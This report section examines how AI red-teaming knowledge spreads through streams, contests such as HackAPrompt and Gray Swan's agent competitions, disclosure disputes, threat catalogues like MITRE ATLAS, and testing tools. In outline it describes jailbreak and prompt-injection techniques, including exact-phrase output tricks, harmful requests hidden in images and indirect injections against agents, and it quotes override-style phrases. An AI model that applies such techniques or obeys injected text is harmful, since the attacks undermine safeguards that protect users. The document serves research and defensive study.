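Confidentiality probably affects security streams even more than programming streams. One programmer whom Chen and colleagues interviewed estimated accidentally revealing a password, access key or other secret about once every six hours of streaming. A security tester may also be looking at a client's system or an unrepaired flaw. Viewers are therefore likely to see many practice targets and old flaws, but little of testers' paid work.

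### Do viewers get better at the work?

*The Other Side of the Screen* (Kokinda and Boyer, 2025) reports on a survey of 39 viewers of software and game development streams and interviews with nine. Viewers most often ranked contact with the streamer and the community as their main reason for watching, with enjoyment close behind. Several started watching to learn something and continued for the company. One watched on a second monitor while working alone because it felt like having other developers in the room.

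In the same survey, 58% said they had used something from a stream in their work. Chen and colleagues found that most of their viewers were satisfied with the streams they had watched, but only a few had directly applied a technique to their daily work. Both findings depend on what people remember and choose to report. Kokinda and Boyer probably reached unusually keen viewers. They recruited partly through streamers' own communities, and nearly three-quarters of their respondents said they were active in chat, compared with fewer than a quarter of the people watching the session with more than 50 viewers.

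Better evidence comes from classrooms, where researchers can compare students' work. *An Empirical Evaluation of Live Coding in CS1* (Shah, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) studied an introductory programming course at the University of California, San Diego. The same instructor taught two groups the same material, writing code in front of one group and explaining finished code to the other. Students chose their lecture times without knowing which method they would get.

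The students who watched the code being written did no better on exams or assignments. Records of their programming also didn't show that they built programs more carefully, fixed bugs more effectively or worked faster. They were more likely to say that they had seen debugging and step-by-step development in lectures, so they had noticed what the instructor was trying to show. More of them also found the lectures too fast.

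The students who watched live coding may still have learned from it. The other group also had a teacher explaining the code, and both groups did weekly programming assignments, which may have hidden any difference between the lectures. The wider evidence is somewhat mixed. An earlier experiment that Shah and colleagues describe found that students who watched live coding did better on a large project, and *I Feel Like I'm Teaching in a Gladiator Ring* (2025) cites research in which live coding reduced unnecessary mental effort and encouraged questions.

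Adding practice to the lectures didn't raise scores either. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Active Live Coding in CS1* (2025), Shah, Rexin and colleagues compared 185 students who only watched an instructor with 348 who also stopped to write code and discuss it with each other. The second group paid more attention, even after the exercise, but learned no more. They saw a correct solution, but the instructor couldn't comment on each student's attempt. Individual correction might have helped, though the study didn't test it.

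Watching can also make people overconfident. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, showed 270 people an eight-second video of someone doing well at a computer game in which players trace a path with the controls reversed. On average, those who watched it once expected to score 56 out of 100, and those who watched it twenty times expected 68. When they played the game themselves, the two groups averaged 48 and 49, respectively.

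Kardas and O'Brien found similar overconfidence with darts and the moonwalk. Their clips were very short and showed physical skills, with nobody explaining or answering questions, so a two-hour stream by a good teacher might work better. But the risk extends beyond physical skills. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) reports that people who watched a short video about energy became less sure of their understanding after doing a demanding task.

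*Learning what they think vs. learning what they do* (2020), a study of how people in organisations learn from each other's experience, finds that observing others' actions and results works better than learning their beliefs when there are few options, large differences between them and no time pressure. A tester attacking a chatbot has countless wordings to try and may have only days before the model changes, so a short statement of what the tester believes might be more useful than a long recording.

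The evidence only partly supports the claim that streams pass on tacit knowledge. Drosos and Guo show that experts reveal things on screen that they might not write down, but they didn't test whether viewers could use any of it. The classroom studies, which tested learners, found no clear advantage for live demonstrations over explanations of finished work.

### An experiment that would help

No published study appears to have measured what people learn from AI security streams, or from streams of capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. A fairly simple experiment could measure this.

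Researchers could recruit 256 people who use chatbots but have never tried to attack one. They would use a model with public weights, so that no company could change it halfway through, and tell it to guard invented passwords. A success would then harm nobody, and scoring it would require no judgement. Everyone would try a few passwords before the training to provide a baseline, and the researchers would then divide them at random into four equal groups:

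| Training for one hour | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Watch unedited recordings of several skilled testers thinking aloud | Whether watching helps |
| Watch the same recordings with the failed attempts removed, using the spare time to watch again | Whether false starts matter |
| Read the testers' written reports | Whether a recording adds anything to a write-up |
| Practise while an experienced tester comments | How much viewers miss without correction |

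Afterwards, the participants would predict their scores and then try to obtain a new set of passwords, each with the same number of attempts. The researchers would count the passwords each participant obtained and note how long they persisted with an approach that wasn't working. Because a model's replies vary, the researchers would also rerun each successful input many times to see whether it had worked by luck. They would separately ask the participants how much they had enjoyed the training.

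With 64 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups. If people who watched the unedited recordings obtained more passwords than those who read the reports, they would have learned something the reports didn't teach. If they predicted higher scores for themselves but didn't obtain more passwords, they would have gained confidence but not skill. Testing them again a month later on a different model would show whether they had learned a general method or only a few tricks that worked on the first model.

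## Competitions and bug bounties

In a contest, everyone attacks the same AI systems under the same rules, and software can record every attempt, including the failures that testers working alone seldom save. The organisers decide what contestants should try to make the model do, how to judge success and who may see the log afterwards, and these decisions affect what anyone can learn from the contest. Bug bounties involve the same decisions, but the company whose system is under attack usually reads the reports first.

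### Did HackAPrompt's goal steer its entrants?

In 2023, more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries entered HackAPrompt, an online prompt injection contest. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes its ten challenges. Each gave a language model an ordinary job, such as translating a sentence or suggesting film titles, and let the entrant supply part of the prompt. The entrant had to make the model print "I have been PWNED" (hacker slang for being beaten) or reveal a hidden key.

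A program could check for the phrase without human judgement, and nobody had to produce anything harmful to win. Schulhoff and colleagues argued that the task still resembled a real attack, because an attacker who wants a model to operate another program may need it to output an exact command.

HackAPrompt's goal, making a model print an exact phrase and nothing else, influenced the entrants' methods. ChatGPT often printed the phrase but then added more text, which made the attempt fail. One team found a way to leave the model no room for extra words, and leaderboard scores rose significantly. That trick could help an attacker who needs an exact command, but not one who wants a long answer to a dangerous question. The phrase was also harmless, so entrants were mostly trying to overcome each challenge's instructions rather than the model's training to refuse harmful requests. HackAPrompt is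 therefore much better evidence about prompt injection than about jailbreaks.

The scoring also influenced entrants. A successful prompt of n tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) on a challenge of difficulty d, from 1 to 10, scored d × (100,000 − n), and a success against ChatGPT counted double. The paper's worked example uses 10,000 instead of 100,000. Cutting a prompt from 500 tokens to 100 would raise the score by only 0.4% under the formula, or about 4% under the example, far less than switching to ChatGPT would.

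The organisers had expected most people to attack GPT-3, which had fewer defences than ChatGPT and was the default on the practice page, but it received only 10% of the practice attempts. ChatGPT received 49%, and FLAN-T5-XXL, which had its own $2,000 prize, received 41%. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the double points for ChatGPT and the prize for FLAN, although some entrants also found FLAN easier to fool in the early challenges. These figures therefore mostly reflect the organisers' incentives, not which models attackers prefer.

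The success rate depended on which attempts were counted. Entrants tried 560,161 prompts on the practice page, and 7.7% worked. They formally submitted 41,596, and 83.2% of those worked, presumably because people had tested them first. The number of attempts was also a poor guide to difficulty. In interviews afterwards, entrants said they had made relatively few attempts at one challenge because they thought it was easy. Nobody solved another challenge, which allowed only emojis, and it probably attracted few attempts because nobody could make progress.

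The practice page stored prompts anonymously, so researchers can't follow one person from a first failure to a success. Schulhoff and colleagues partly made up for this by asking the top three teams to describe their strategies and publishing the replies with the paper. They also named four of the winners as co-authors.

### The DEF CON events

In August 2023, AI Village and two partner organisations ran the first Generative Red Team challenge at DEF CON. According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), 2,244 participants held over 17,000 conversations with eight models in two and a half days. That is an average of fewer than eight conversations per person, whereas HackAPrompt's entrants averaged more than 200 prompts each. A conversation can contain several prompts, but the event was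 much more like a public open day, and most visitors evidently took part only briefly.

The most successful strategies in these short attempts, such as asking for a story, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. A visitor who sounded like an authority on a subject could also get a model to agree with something false. The organisers concluded that ordinary users might mislead a model in the same way by accident, something a few dedicated experts might have missed.

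The organisers didn't label the conversations by vendor, so their data can't show which company's model did worst. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, and others supplied a model surrounded by filters. An outsider who finds a failure in the data can't tell whether the model was weak or just had no filter. The organisers describe their analysis as independent, though they let the participating companies review the report before publication.

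During the event, an Associated Press story in Fortune warned readers not to expect findings until about February 2024, six months later.

Shea-Blymyer entered the second event, held in August 2024, where OLMo was the only target. CSET described it as less flashy and more procedural than the first. A team of judges read every report by hand. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 they had set aside.

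Most contestants came from security, where one working attack is usually enough to prove a flaw, and they began by submitting single jailbreaks. The judges wanted evidence of a pattern. To keep people interested, they introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single example and kept $500 for a systematic failure. Contestants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying the $50 reward for jailbreaks.

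One security engineer was annoyed when the judges rejected his first reports and again when they changed the rules. After several conversations with them, he learned to demonstrate wider failures, and he earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. He learned a different way of working from the prizes and the judges' advice, much as Shea-Blymyer did.

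Software recorded every prompt and reply, so contestants couldn't pick out a few failures and present them as typical. Spot checks caught several reports whose claims didn't match the data. But contestants had no tool for marking each reply as safe or unsafe, and had to explain their judgements in the text of the report. McGregor and colleagues thought such a tool would have helped more than anything else. They had tried automatic scoring, which proved "more confusing than useful".

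The organisers had also set up OLMo's separate filter incorrectly, which contestants couldn't see. They thought it would block harmful requests, but it asked OLMo the question again with an added instruction to refuse, and OLMo didn't always refuse. The log therefore accurately recorded a system that the organisers hadn't meant to test. They also didn't show contestants a separate page of OLMo's usage rules, which already ruled out the legal advice that won Shea-Blymyer his prize.

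McGregor and colleagues published their paper in October 2024, two months after the event, and the developers began correcting OLMo's documentation during the contest. Both groups could work quickly because there were only 200 reports. Judges of ordinary bug bounties now face far more reports. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently closed their bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The bounty company HackerOne paused another programme in March 2026 because it couldn't keep up.

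### Attacking agents

Later contests moved from chatbots to agents, which read emails and web pages and take actions for their users. The security company Gray Swan ran one of the largest late in 2025, with a prize fund of $40,000. Contestants attacked the agents with prompt injections. CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards body NIST, helped to analyse the contest and summarises it in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

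Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave the user no hint of it. A program could check the action, and a language model scored the message from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with a pass mark of 7. The researchers chose the pass mark from experience in earlier contests and didn't tune it for this one.

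Contestants made 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one on every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

Afterwards the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest targets, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat the strongest model are therefore the most useful, both for criminals and for developers of weaker models to study.

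Individual skill was visible even at this scale. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of the families each came from a single contestant. The most successful family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If its author hadn't entered, the researchers might have concluded that the models shared fewer weaknesses.

The success rates are only a rough measure of how secure a model is. Contestants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause, which made their job easier than a real attacker's. But the software judged only the attempts that contestants submitted, which were about a quarter of the total. The researchers divided successes by all attempts, so an attack that worked but wasn't submitted would count as a failure. The rate also depends on who takes part, since a thousand extra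 beginners would lower it without making any model safer. To keep the comparison between models fair, Gray Swan hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each contestant, which stopped everyone from choosing the same famous model.

### Gray Swan's relaunch

Gray Swan has turned such contests into a regular business. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, lists six rounds of the agent contest between late 2025 and August 2026. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched Arena, the website where it holds its contests, with a contest offering $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as the sponsors.

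Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. When Arena opened in September 2024, contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Contestants now have to set up test environments and plan how an agent will come across their text, which takes much more technical knowledge.

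About 15,000 people belong to Arena's Discord channel, and Fredrikson said the number would be falling if the company hadn't worked hard to keep members interested. But membership overstates the size of the community. The 2025 agent contest had 464 participants, equal to about 3% of that membership. Most members may only read, as most members of Reddit's jailbreak forum apparently do.

Fredrikson has a commercial interest in describing good testers as scarce, since his company finds them for AI developers. Still, his account matches what Hughes and colleagues found on the cybercrime forums. Fredrikson also thinks a student from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of practice. The new Arena has permanent exercises for beginners, training certificates and a route into paid testing for the best contestants.

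Some of that paid testing happens in private contests that Gray Swan runs for AI developers. Gray Swan vets the participants, who sign non-disclosure agreements. They sometimes attack models without the usual safeguards, whereas every model in the public Arena has them. Private contestants may therefore learn what a model would do if its defences failed completely, but they can't tell anyone outside.

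### Who keeps the attacks

Contestants can save their own attacks, but only the organiser has the full set. The organiser therefore decides in practice what outsiders can study, regardless of who legally owns the text.

| Contest | Participants | What they produced | Results published | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | About 600,000 prompts | November 2023 | All the prompts |
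| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 | Over 17,000 conversations | 2024 | Conversations without vendors' names |
| DEF CON, August 2024 | 495 | 200 reports | October 2024 | A paper and revised documentation for the model |
| Anthropic's challenge, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | March 2025 | A summary |
| Agent contest, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 attempts | March 2026 | A paper, test software and 95 attacks |

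HackAPrompt's organisers told their sponsors before the contest that they would release everything, and they gave companies no private access before the release. They argued that people could already find many jailbreaks online and that the prompts contained nothing harmful. The second argument depended on what they had asked entrants to make the models do. If the goal had been to extract instructions for making a weapon, they could hardly have published every successful exchange.

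Gray Swan used to emphasise openness too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on its earlier agent contest, describes adding contestants' attacks to open benchmarks (standard sets of tests) and live leaderboards. After the late 2025 contest, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, while CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute received everything. The public received 95 attacks, about 1% of the successful ones. All 95 had worked on Qwen and failed on every model with secret weights, so outside researchers got the attacks that reveal least about the strongest systems.

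Researchers can download the test software and try their own attacks, or ask Gray Swan to test a model against the larger private set. This can show a small developer how often its agent fails, but the developer would probably need to see some of the successful attacks to fix the agent.

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether the public in public red-teaming events is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They point out that participants test systems companies have already built and have no say in how to build them. But they also think the events teach people how AI fails, and contestants can take that knowledge with them even if the organiser keeps the log.

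### The argument over Anthropic's data

Contestants raised the question of ownership in February 2025, after Anthropic had built new filters to stop its model Claude from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had already held an invitation-only bounty, in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a jailbreak counted as "universal" only if it produced detailed answers to all ten.

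Anthropic then ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February with eight levels, each requiring a forbidden answer from the model. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker well known for jailbreaking new models, described his attempt in Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025). He said that he passed about four levels, then found a fault in the website that let him reach the end by repeatedly resubmitting an old answer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* confirms that a fault let people advance without jailbreaking the model.

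By Pliny's account, Anthropic repaired the site, announced that nobody had won and invited people to try again. He was back at the first level, and he asked what he would gain from starting over and whether Anthropic would publish the data the community was giving it for free. Anthropic offered money instead, but he refused to take part unless it released the data, which it did not do.

*How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, published by HackerOne, reports that Anthropic offered $30,000 in two prizes and eventually paid $55,000 to four teams, one of which had a universal jailbreak. The Decoder (2025) quotes a post in which Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated that contestants had spent 3,700 hours before anyone passed all eight levels. HackerOne credits the contestants with showing Anthropic where its filters needed work.

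HackerOne doesn't discuss releasing the data in its account, but there was a good reason for caution. The successful chats could contain the information that the filters were meant to block. Anthropic could have deleted the answers and published only the questions, but readers might then have tried the same methods on other companies' models with weaker filters or none. The case for caution is much stronger for the successful chats than for the hundreds of thousands of failed ones, and it gets weaker as Anthropic replaces the filters.

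Pliny said he would accept a delay before publication. LMSYS (2024), a research group known for its public chatbot rankings, had already planned a short delay, similar to that in coordinated disclosure, before opening the data from a game in which players tried to make models say rude words.

Even people who campaign for openness can't always share what they learn. Pliny's colleague John V said on the podcast that their group, BT6, presses clients to publish their data, but some contracts forbid any disclosure. The group signs these contracts if the alternative is never seeing the newest systems, and what it learns stays private. "We're open source up until we can't be," he said. The podcast guests also said that AI security start-ups copy messages from their public Discord server to build products, so people who share openly may get nothing back.

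### Cathedral and the bounty rules

In October 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with another group of outsiders, this time over a conventional break-in. Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which normally permits attacks by outsiders who follow its rules.

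Cathedral and Anthropic disagreed about whether Cathedral had kept to the rules. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives both sides, citing the Washington Post. Cathedral reached meeting records, salary details and internal messages about advanced models. It called the finding a wake-up call for American companies and said it had followed good research practice by looking at as little data as possible.

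Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they had first tried for several days to break into its own software and failed, and that they never reached customers' conversations with its models or the models themselves. The company accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems.

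Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. His judgement supports Cathedral on the importance of the flaw but doesn't settle whether its researchers broke the rules by looking at more than they should have.

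Both companies also had something to gain from the story. Cathedral sells protection against such attacks, and Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. At DEF CON in 2024, judges could compare a contestant's claims with a log that the contestant didn't control. A log that both sides had agreed to in advance would have helped here too, because outsiders could have asked a neutral person to check it for anything Cathedral hadn't reported.

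### Is the secrecy worth it?

Keeping a new attack private for a while is usually reasonable. Dziemian and colleagues found that the attacks that beat the strongest model also beat all the others, so publishing one would put many companies' users at risk at once. Secrecy also makes some tests possible, because a developer is unlikely to let strangers attack a model without safeguards if they can publish the results immediately.

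Sponsors might also be less willing to pay if their competitors got the data for free, though the evidence for this is weaker. HackAPrompt had 13 sponsors, including OpenAI and Preamble, and all of them knew the prompts would become public. But their prize fund was only $37,500, and the prompts made models print a silly phrase. Companies may feel differently about releasing the data from a $300,000 contest to attack products that people are using.

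Secrecy mostly harms people who have no say in it. University researchers can't check how the judges scored an attack or test other explanations of why it worked. Small developers, whose models may be easier to break, don't see the attacks they most need to defend against. Beginners have fewer good examples to learn from. McGregor and colleagues noticed this last problem at DEF CON, where many contestants didn't know what an acceptable report looked like. They suggested publishing successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones, for others to study.

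Organisers could release much more data without publishing any attack text. For each attempt, they could list an anonymous contestant ID, the time, the target and the verdict. Outsiders could then count each contestant's failures before their first success, and see whether people improved with practice or a few were good from the start. This is close to the record that Collins wanted from experimenters, and most of it is already in the organisers' logs.

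## Taxonomies, databases and tools that record attacks

Contest organisers hold the largest collections of attacks on AI systems, but most of them stay private. Testers who want to share a technique widely can propose it for a public catalogue. The best-known catalogue for AI is ATLAS, which belongs to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE built it with Microsoft in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and renamed it the following year, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*.

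ATLAS divides attacks into tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to do at one stage, such as getting access to a model or evading its defences. A technique is a way of doing it. A case study describes one attack as a series of techniques. These shared labels let people compare attacks on different products. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous supervision, it mapped the attacks this way to find the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these techniques may stop several attacks.

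MITRE also labels each technique by the evidence for it. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. A hobbyist's discovery can therefore get into ATLAS before any criminal tries it. MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, ATT&CK, excludes techniques that only researchers or red teams have used, according to MITRE's *Contribute*. The ATLAS labels don't show how often a technique works, so one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can have the same label as one that nearly always succeeds.

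### One attack, field by field

Microsoft's AI red team uses ATLAS's labels in its records and has published several of those records. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused harmful requests sent as text but often complied when they were in an image. The table compares what the team recorded with what another tester would want to know.

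| Field | What Microsoft recorded | What another tester would still need |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that reads images and text | Its name, version and any filters |
| Actor | A hostile user | The testers' experience and how long they spent |
| Tactics and techniques | Access to the model, then prompt injection to evade its defences | The other techniques they tried and how those failed |
| Procedure | Two short steps | The number of attempts and how many succeeded |
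| Weakness | Insufficient safety training | Why the training worked better for text than for images |
| Impact | Illegal content | How the team judged the model's replies |

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a procedure as "the steps required to reproduce an attack". A skilled reader could try the general idea from their two steps but, if it failed, couldn't tell whether the model had changed, the reader had made a mistake or the attack often fails. The phrases "usually refused" and "often complied" would be much more useful with numbers.

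The labels can also mislead someone who searches by them. The team filed the case under prompt injection, although its title includes "jailbreaking" and the attacker is the user. It filed another case, in which a user persuaded a model to help with scams, under jailbreaks. A search for jailbreaks by label would therefore miss the first case. Both cases list almost the same weakness, insufficient safety training, which is true of nearly any jailbreak and gives a developer little idea of what to change.

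Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote these records to illustrate lessons for a general audience, so the team's internal files may contain much more. Outsiders have only the published versions. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, but the paper describes only five cases.

### Where a finding can go

ATLAS has grown faster lately. MITRE (2021) listed 15 case studies in October 2021, and there were 33 by September 2025. EC-Council, an organisation that certifies security professionals, counted 57 case studies and 170 techniques in August 2026. The figure of 170 probably includes sub-techniques, which MITRE counts separately. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has made proposals easier to submit and now releases updates every month. Still, DEF CON alone had 105 talks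 with AI as a main theme in 2025. Not all of them described attacks, but 57 case studies in nearly six years can cover only a small part of what practitioners have shown each other.

OWASP, a non-profit group best known for its list of common website flaws, publishes a list of ten risks for applications that use language models and another ten for agents. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects failures of AI systems, including bias and security flaws. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has assigned ID numbers to publicly known software flaws since 1999. MITRE runs it for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and it has more than 300,000 entries.

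| Record | Who may submit | Who checks | What counts as an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Anyone | MITRE | A technique, a defence or a case study |
| OWASP lists | Volunteers and public commenters | The project's volunteers | A general type of risk |
| AVID | Anyone | AVID's editors | A failure of an AI system, with evidence |
| CVE | Anyone | The vendor or another authorised organisation | A flaw in a particular product |

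Suppose a tester gets a shop's chatbot to reveal other customers' orders by hiding instructions in a product review. If the software's vendor accepts this as a flaw, it can get a CVE number, and every company using the software can check whether it has installed the fix. If the tester writes up the stages of the attack, MITRE may add it to ATLAS as a case study. AVID could record the evidence that this system failed. In the OWASP lists, the finding would fall under "prompt injection", which is already the first item on the list for language models. It might support keeping that item first, but readers couldn't reconstruct the attack from the list.

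CVE suits this example because there is a product to repair, but it suits a jailbreak much less well. The vendor may be able to make the jailbreak rarer but not remove it, and nobody has settled whether a reworded version is the same flaw or a new one. One model's flaw can also recur in dozens of products built on the same technology, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* points out.

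Many findings probably never reach any of these records because reporting them is difficult. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) presented a call by 34 specialists for common reporting rules and legal protection for outside researchers. A follow-up paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they asked for different information and rarely passed reports on. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), even experienced researchers often don't know where to report a flaw, so many jailbreaks end up on social media. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could also take a day or more of filling in forms, which discourages reporting.

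The reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, is a single form that anyone can use. It has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, and it hides questions that don't apply. Finished reports are machine-readable, so the reporter can send them to several developers, to AVID and to government agencies. When the system opened in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. The required fields are few enough that a hobbyist might fill them in, but a report with only those six will probably leave out much of what another tester needs, and a developer who wants the rest will have to ask for it.

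### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Before anyone can record a chatbot's output as a flaw, somebody often has to say what the model is for. A convincing threatening letter might be exactly what a novelist wants, but it would be a serious failure in a product for schoolchildren. In ordinary software, people can usually recognise a flaw without reading the manual, such as when a stranger can open another customer's files.

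Sven Cattell, who runs AI Village, made this the main point of "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", his chapter in *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*. The almanack is a report for policymakers on the 2024 conference from DEF CON Franklin, a joint project of DEF CON and the University of Chicago. After organising two public red-teaming events, Cattell concluded that publicly red teaming a model isn't possible, because developers' documentation of what their models should do is scattered and incomplete. Model cards were meant to solve this, but he thinks most don't.

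Cattell also distinguishes evaluation, which tests for known problems, from red teaming, which looks for unknown ones. He says that when governments ask companies to red team a model before release, they mostly get evaluation. No company can write tests for every use of a general-purpose model, so its staff will always miss some cases. Makers of ordinary software deal with such cases by inviting outsiders to report them, and Cattell wants AI developers to do the same.

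He would begin with the uses and restrictions a developer intends, rather than a list of harms. The developer would publish these with its evaluations in a standard format. An outsider could then report either that the model breaks a restriction or that an evaluation misses a problem it should have caught. A report would need a written explanation and statistics showing that the defences are too easy to beat in a situation the developer meant to cover. He expects developers to make any break "expensive and short lived", not to make a model unbreakable. Accepted reports would become new tests, so the evaluations would improve with use.

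At the 2024 event, whether a flaw counted as new could depend on which document was used to judge it. Shea-Blymyer won his prize for false legal answers from OLMo, which were a discovery under the model card but a known limit under the usage rules.

A tester can already report a chatbot for revealing a stranger's medical records, and doesn't need a model card to know that it shouldn't. Cattell therefore goes too far in saying that public red teaming is impossible without good documentation. His argument is stronger for borderline cases, which take up much of the judges' time.

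His plan also has a weakness that he doesn't discuss. If a flaw is a departure from what the developer promised, a developer can reduce its flaws by promising less, for example by forbidding every risky use in its terms and calling each failure misuse. Some harms also break no rule because nobody has thought to forbid them. Because models had become more persuasive, Microsoft's red team tested whether one could talk people into scams, and Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that exploring such unfamiliar harms is one of a red team's main jobs. A public record would need a place for findings that break no stated rule, perhaps as proposals for new rules.

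In the abstract of a 2024 talk, which tl;dr sec reproduces, Cattell complained that people were misusing the term "red teaming" and called his own first event at DEF CON the "misnamed Generative Red Team". He wrote that some of the new work consisted of stopping models from saying embarrassing things and involved no adversary.

The DEF CON 33 edition of the Almanack, published on 23 February 2026, argues that global standards for AI red teaming are "largely performative", according to University of Chicago (2026). It calls for standards bodies that are independent of governments and trusted around the world, because the industry hasn't provided any. The first edition had called for AI and security specialists to work out methods together. A new body could decide between competing methods, but developers would still need to say what their models are for.

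### What testers want in a report

Shea-Blymyer learned at the 2024 event how much depends on the report. With his CSET colleague Jessica Ji, he later interviewed 17 people who red team AI systems about how they write theirs. Ji and Shea-Blymyer, in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, found that the employer and the threat model mostly determined how people tested. A threat model is a description of the system, who might attack or misuse it and what could go wrong. The practitioners agreed that a report should contain four things:

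- the threat model
- details of the method
- the harms that testers got the system to produce
- information that somebody can use to reduce the problem

Microsoft's image case does fairly well on the first and third. But it only outlines the method, and "insufficient safety training" gives little help to the person who has to fix the model. At Microsoft, the red team finds problems and product teams fix them. This makes the written report even more important, because the product teams may not have seen the attack.

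"Details of the method" is vague, so a reporting standard would have to specify which details. CSET has a longer list. At DEF CON 33, Ji and Evelyn Yee went through the choices behind a red-teaming exercise, which Bozdemir's notes for HackerOne, *DEF CON 33*, record. They include the number of testers and their expertise, the time and money spent, the version of the target, its filters, and what counted as success. A report with all of these would still lack the number of attempts the first success took, which Collins wanted experimenters to report.

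Agreement among 17 practitioners doesn't mean such reports will appear. Some testers don't keep notes, and others have contracts that forbid publishing. A shared format can't do much about either problem, though it can help people who are willing to share but don't know what readers need.

### Putting know-how into tools

A tester can also pass on a technique by building it into software. People can then use the technique without understanding it or even knowing it exists. Microsoft's red team did this with PyRIT, a free toolkit, because it had too many products to test by hand. Others can download a collection of attacks and run them all against a new model overnight.

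CSET surveyed 23 such tools and related resources. Eighteen could test a model directly, and the other five helped in ways such as generating prompts. Tools at one extreme, such as NVIDIA's Garak, run a fixed set of attacks. They are convenient, but they can't change approach mid-conversation, and they go out of date unless somebody keeps adding attacks. Many had no active developer. Frameworks at the other extreme, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, can run almost any test, but users have to supply the attacks and often the code. People who can't program are therefore limited to the tests that a tool's makers chose to include.

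The tools were much better at recording attacks than at recording testers' judgement of the results. More than half used an AI model to score the target's replies, and none had a built-in way for people to score them. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the scores were. Many tools also reduce a run to an attack success rate. A full log keeps every prompt and reply, so somebody can check the scores later, but a long log is hard to read. If users save only the success rate, they lose any unusual replies that an experienced tester would have used to decide where to look next.

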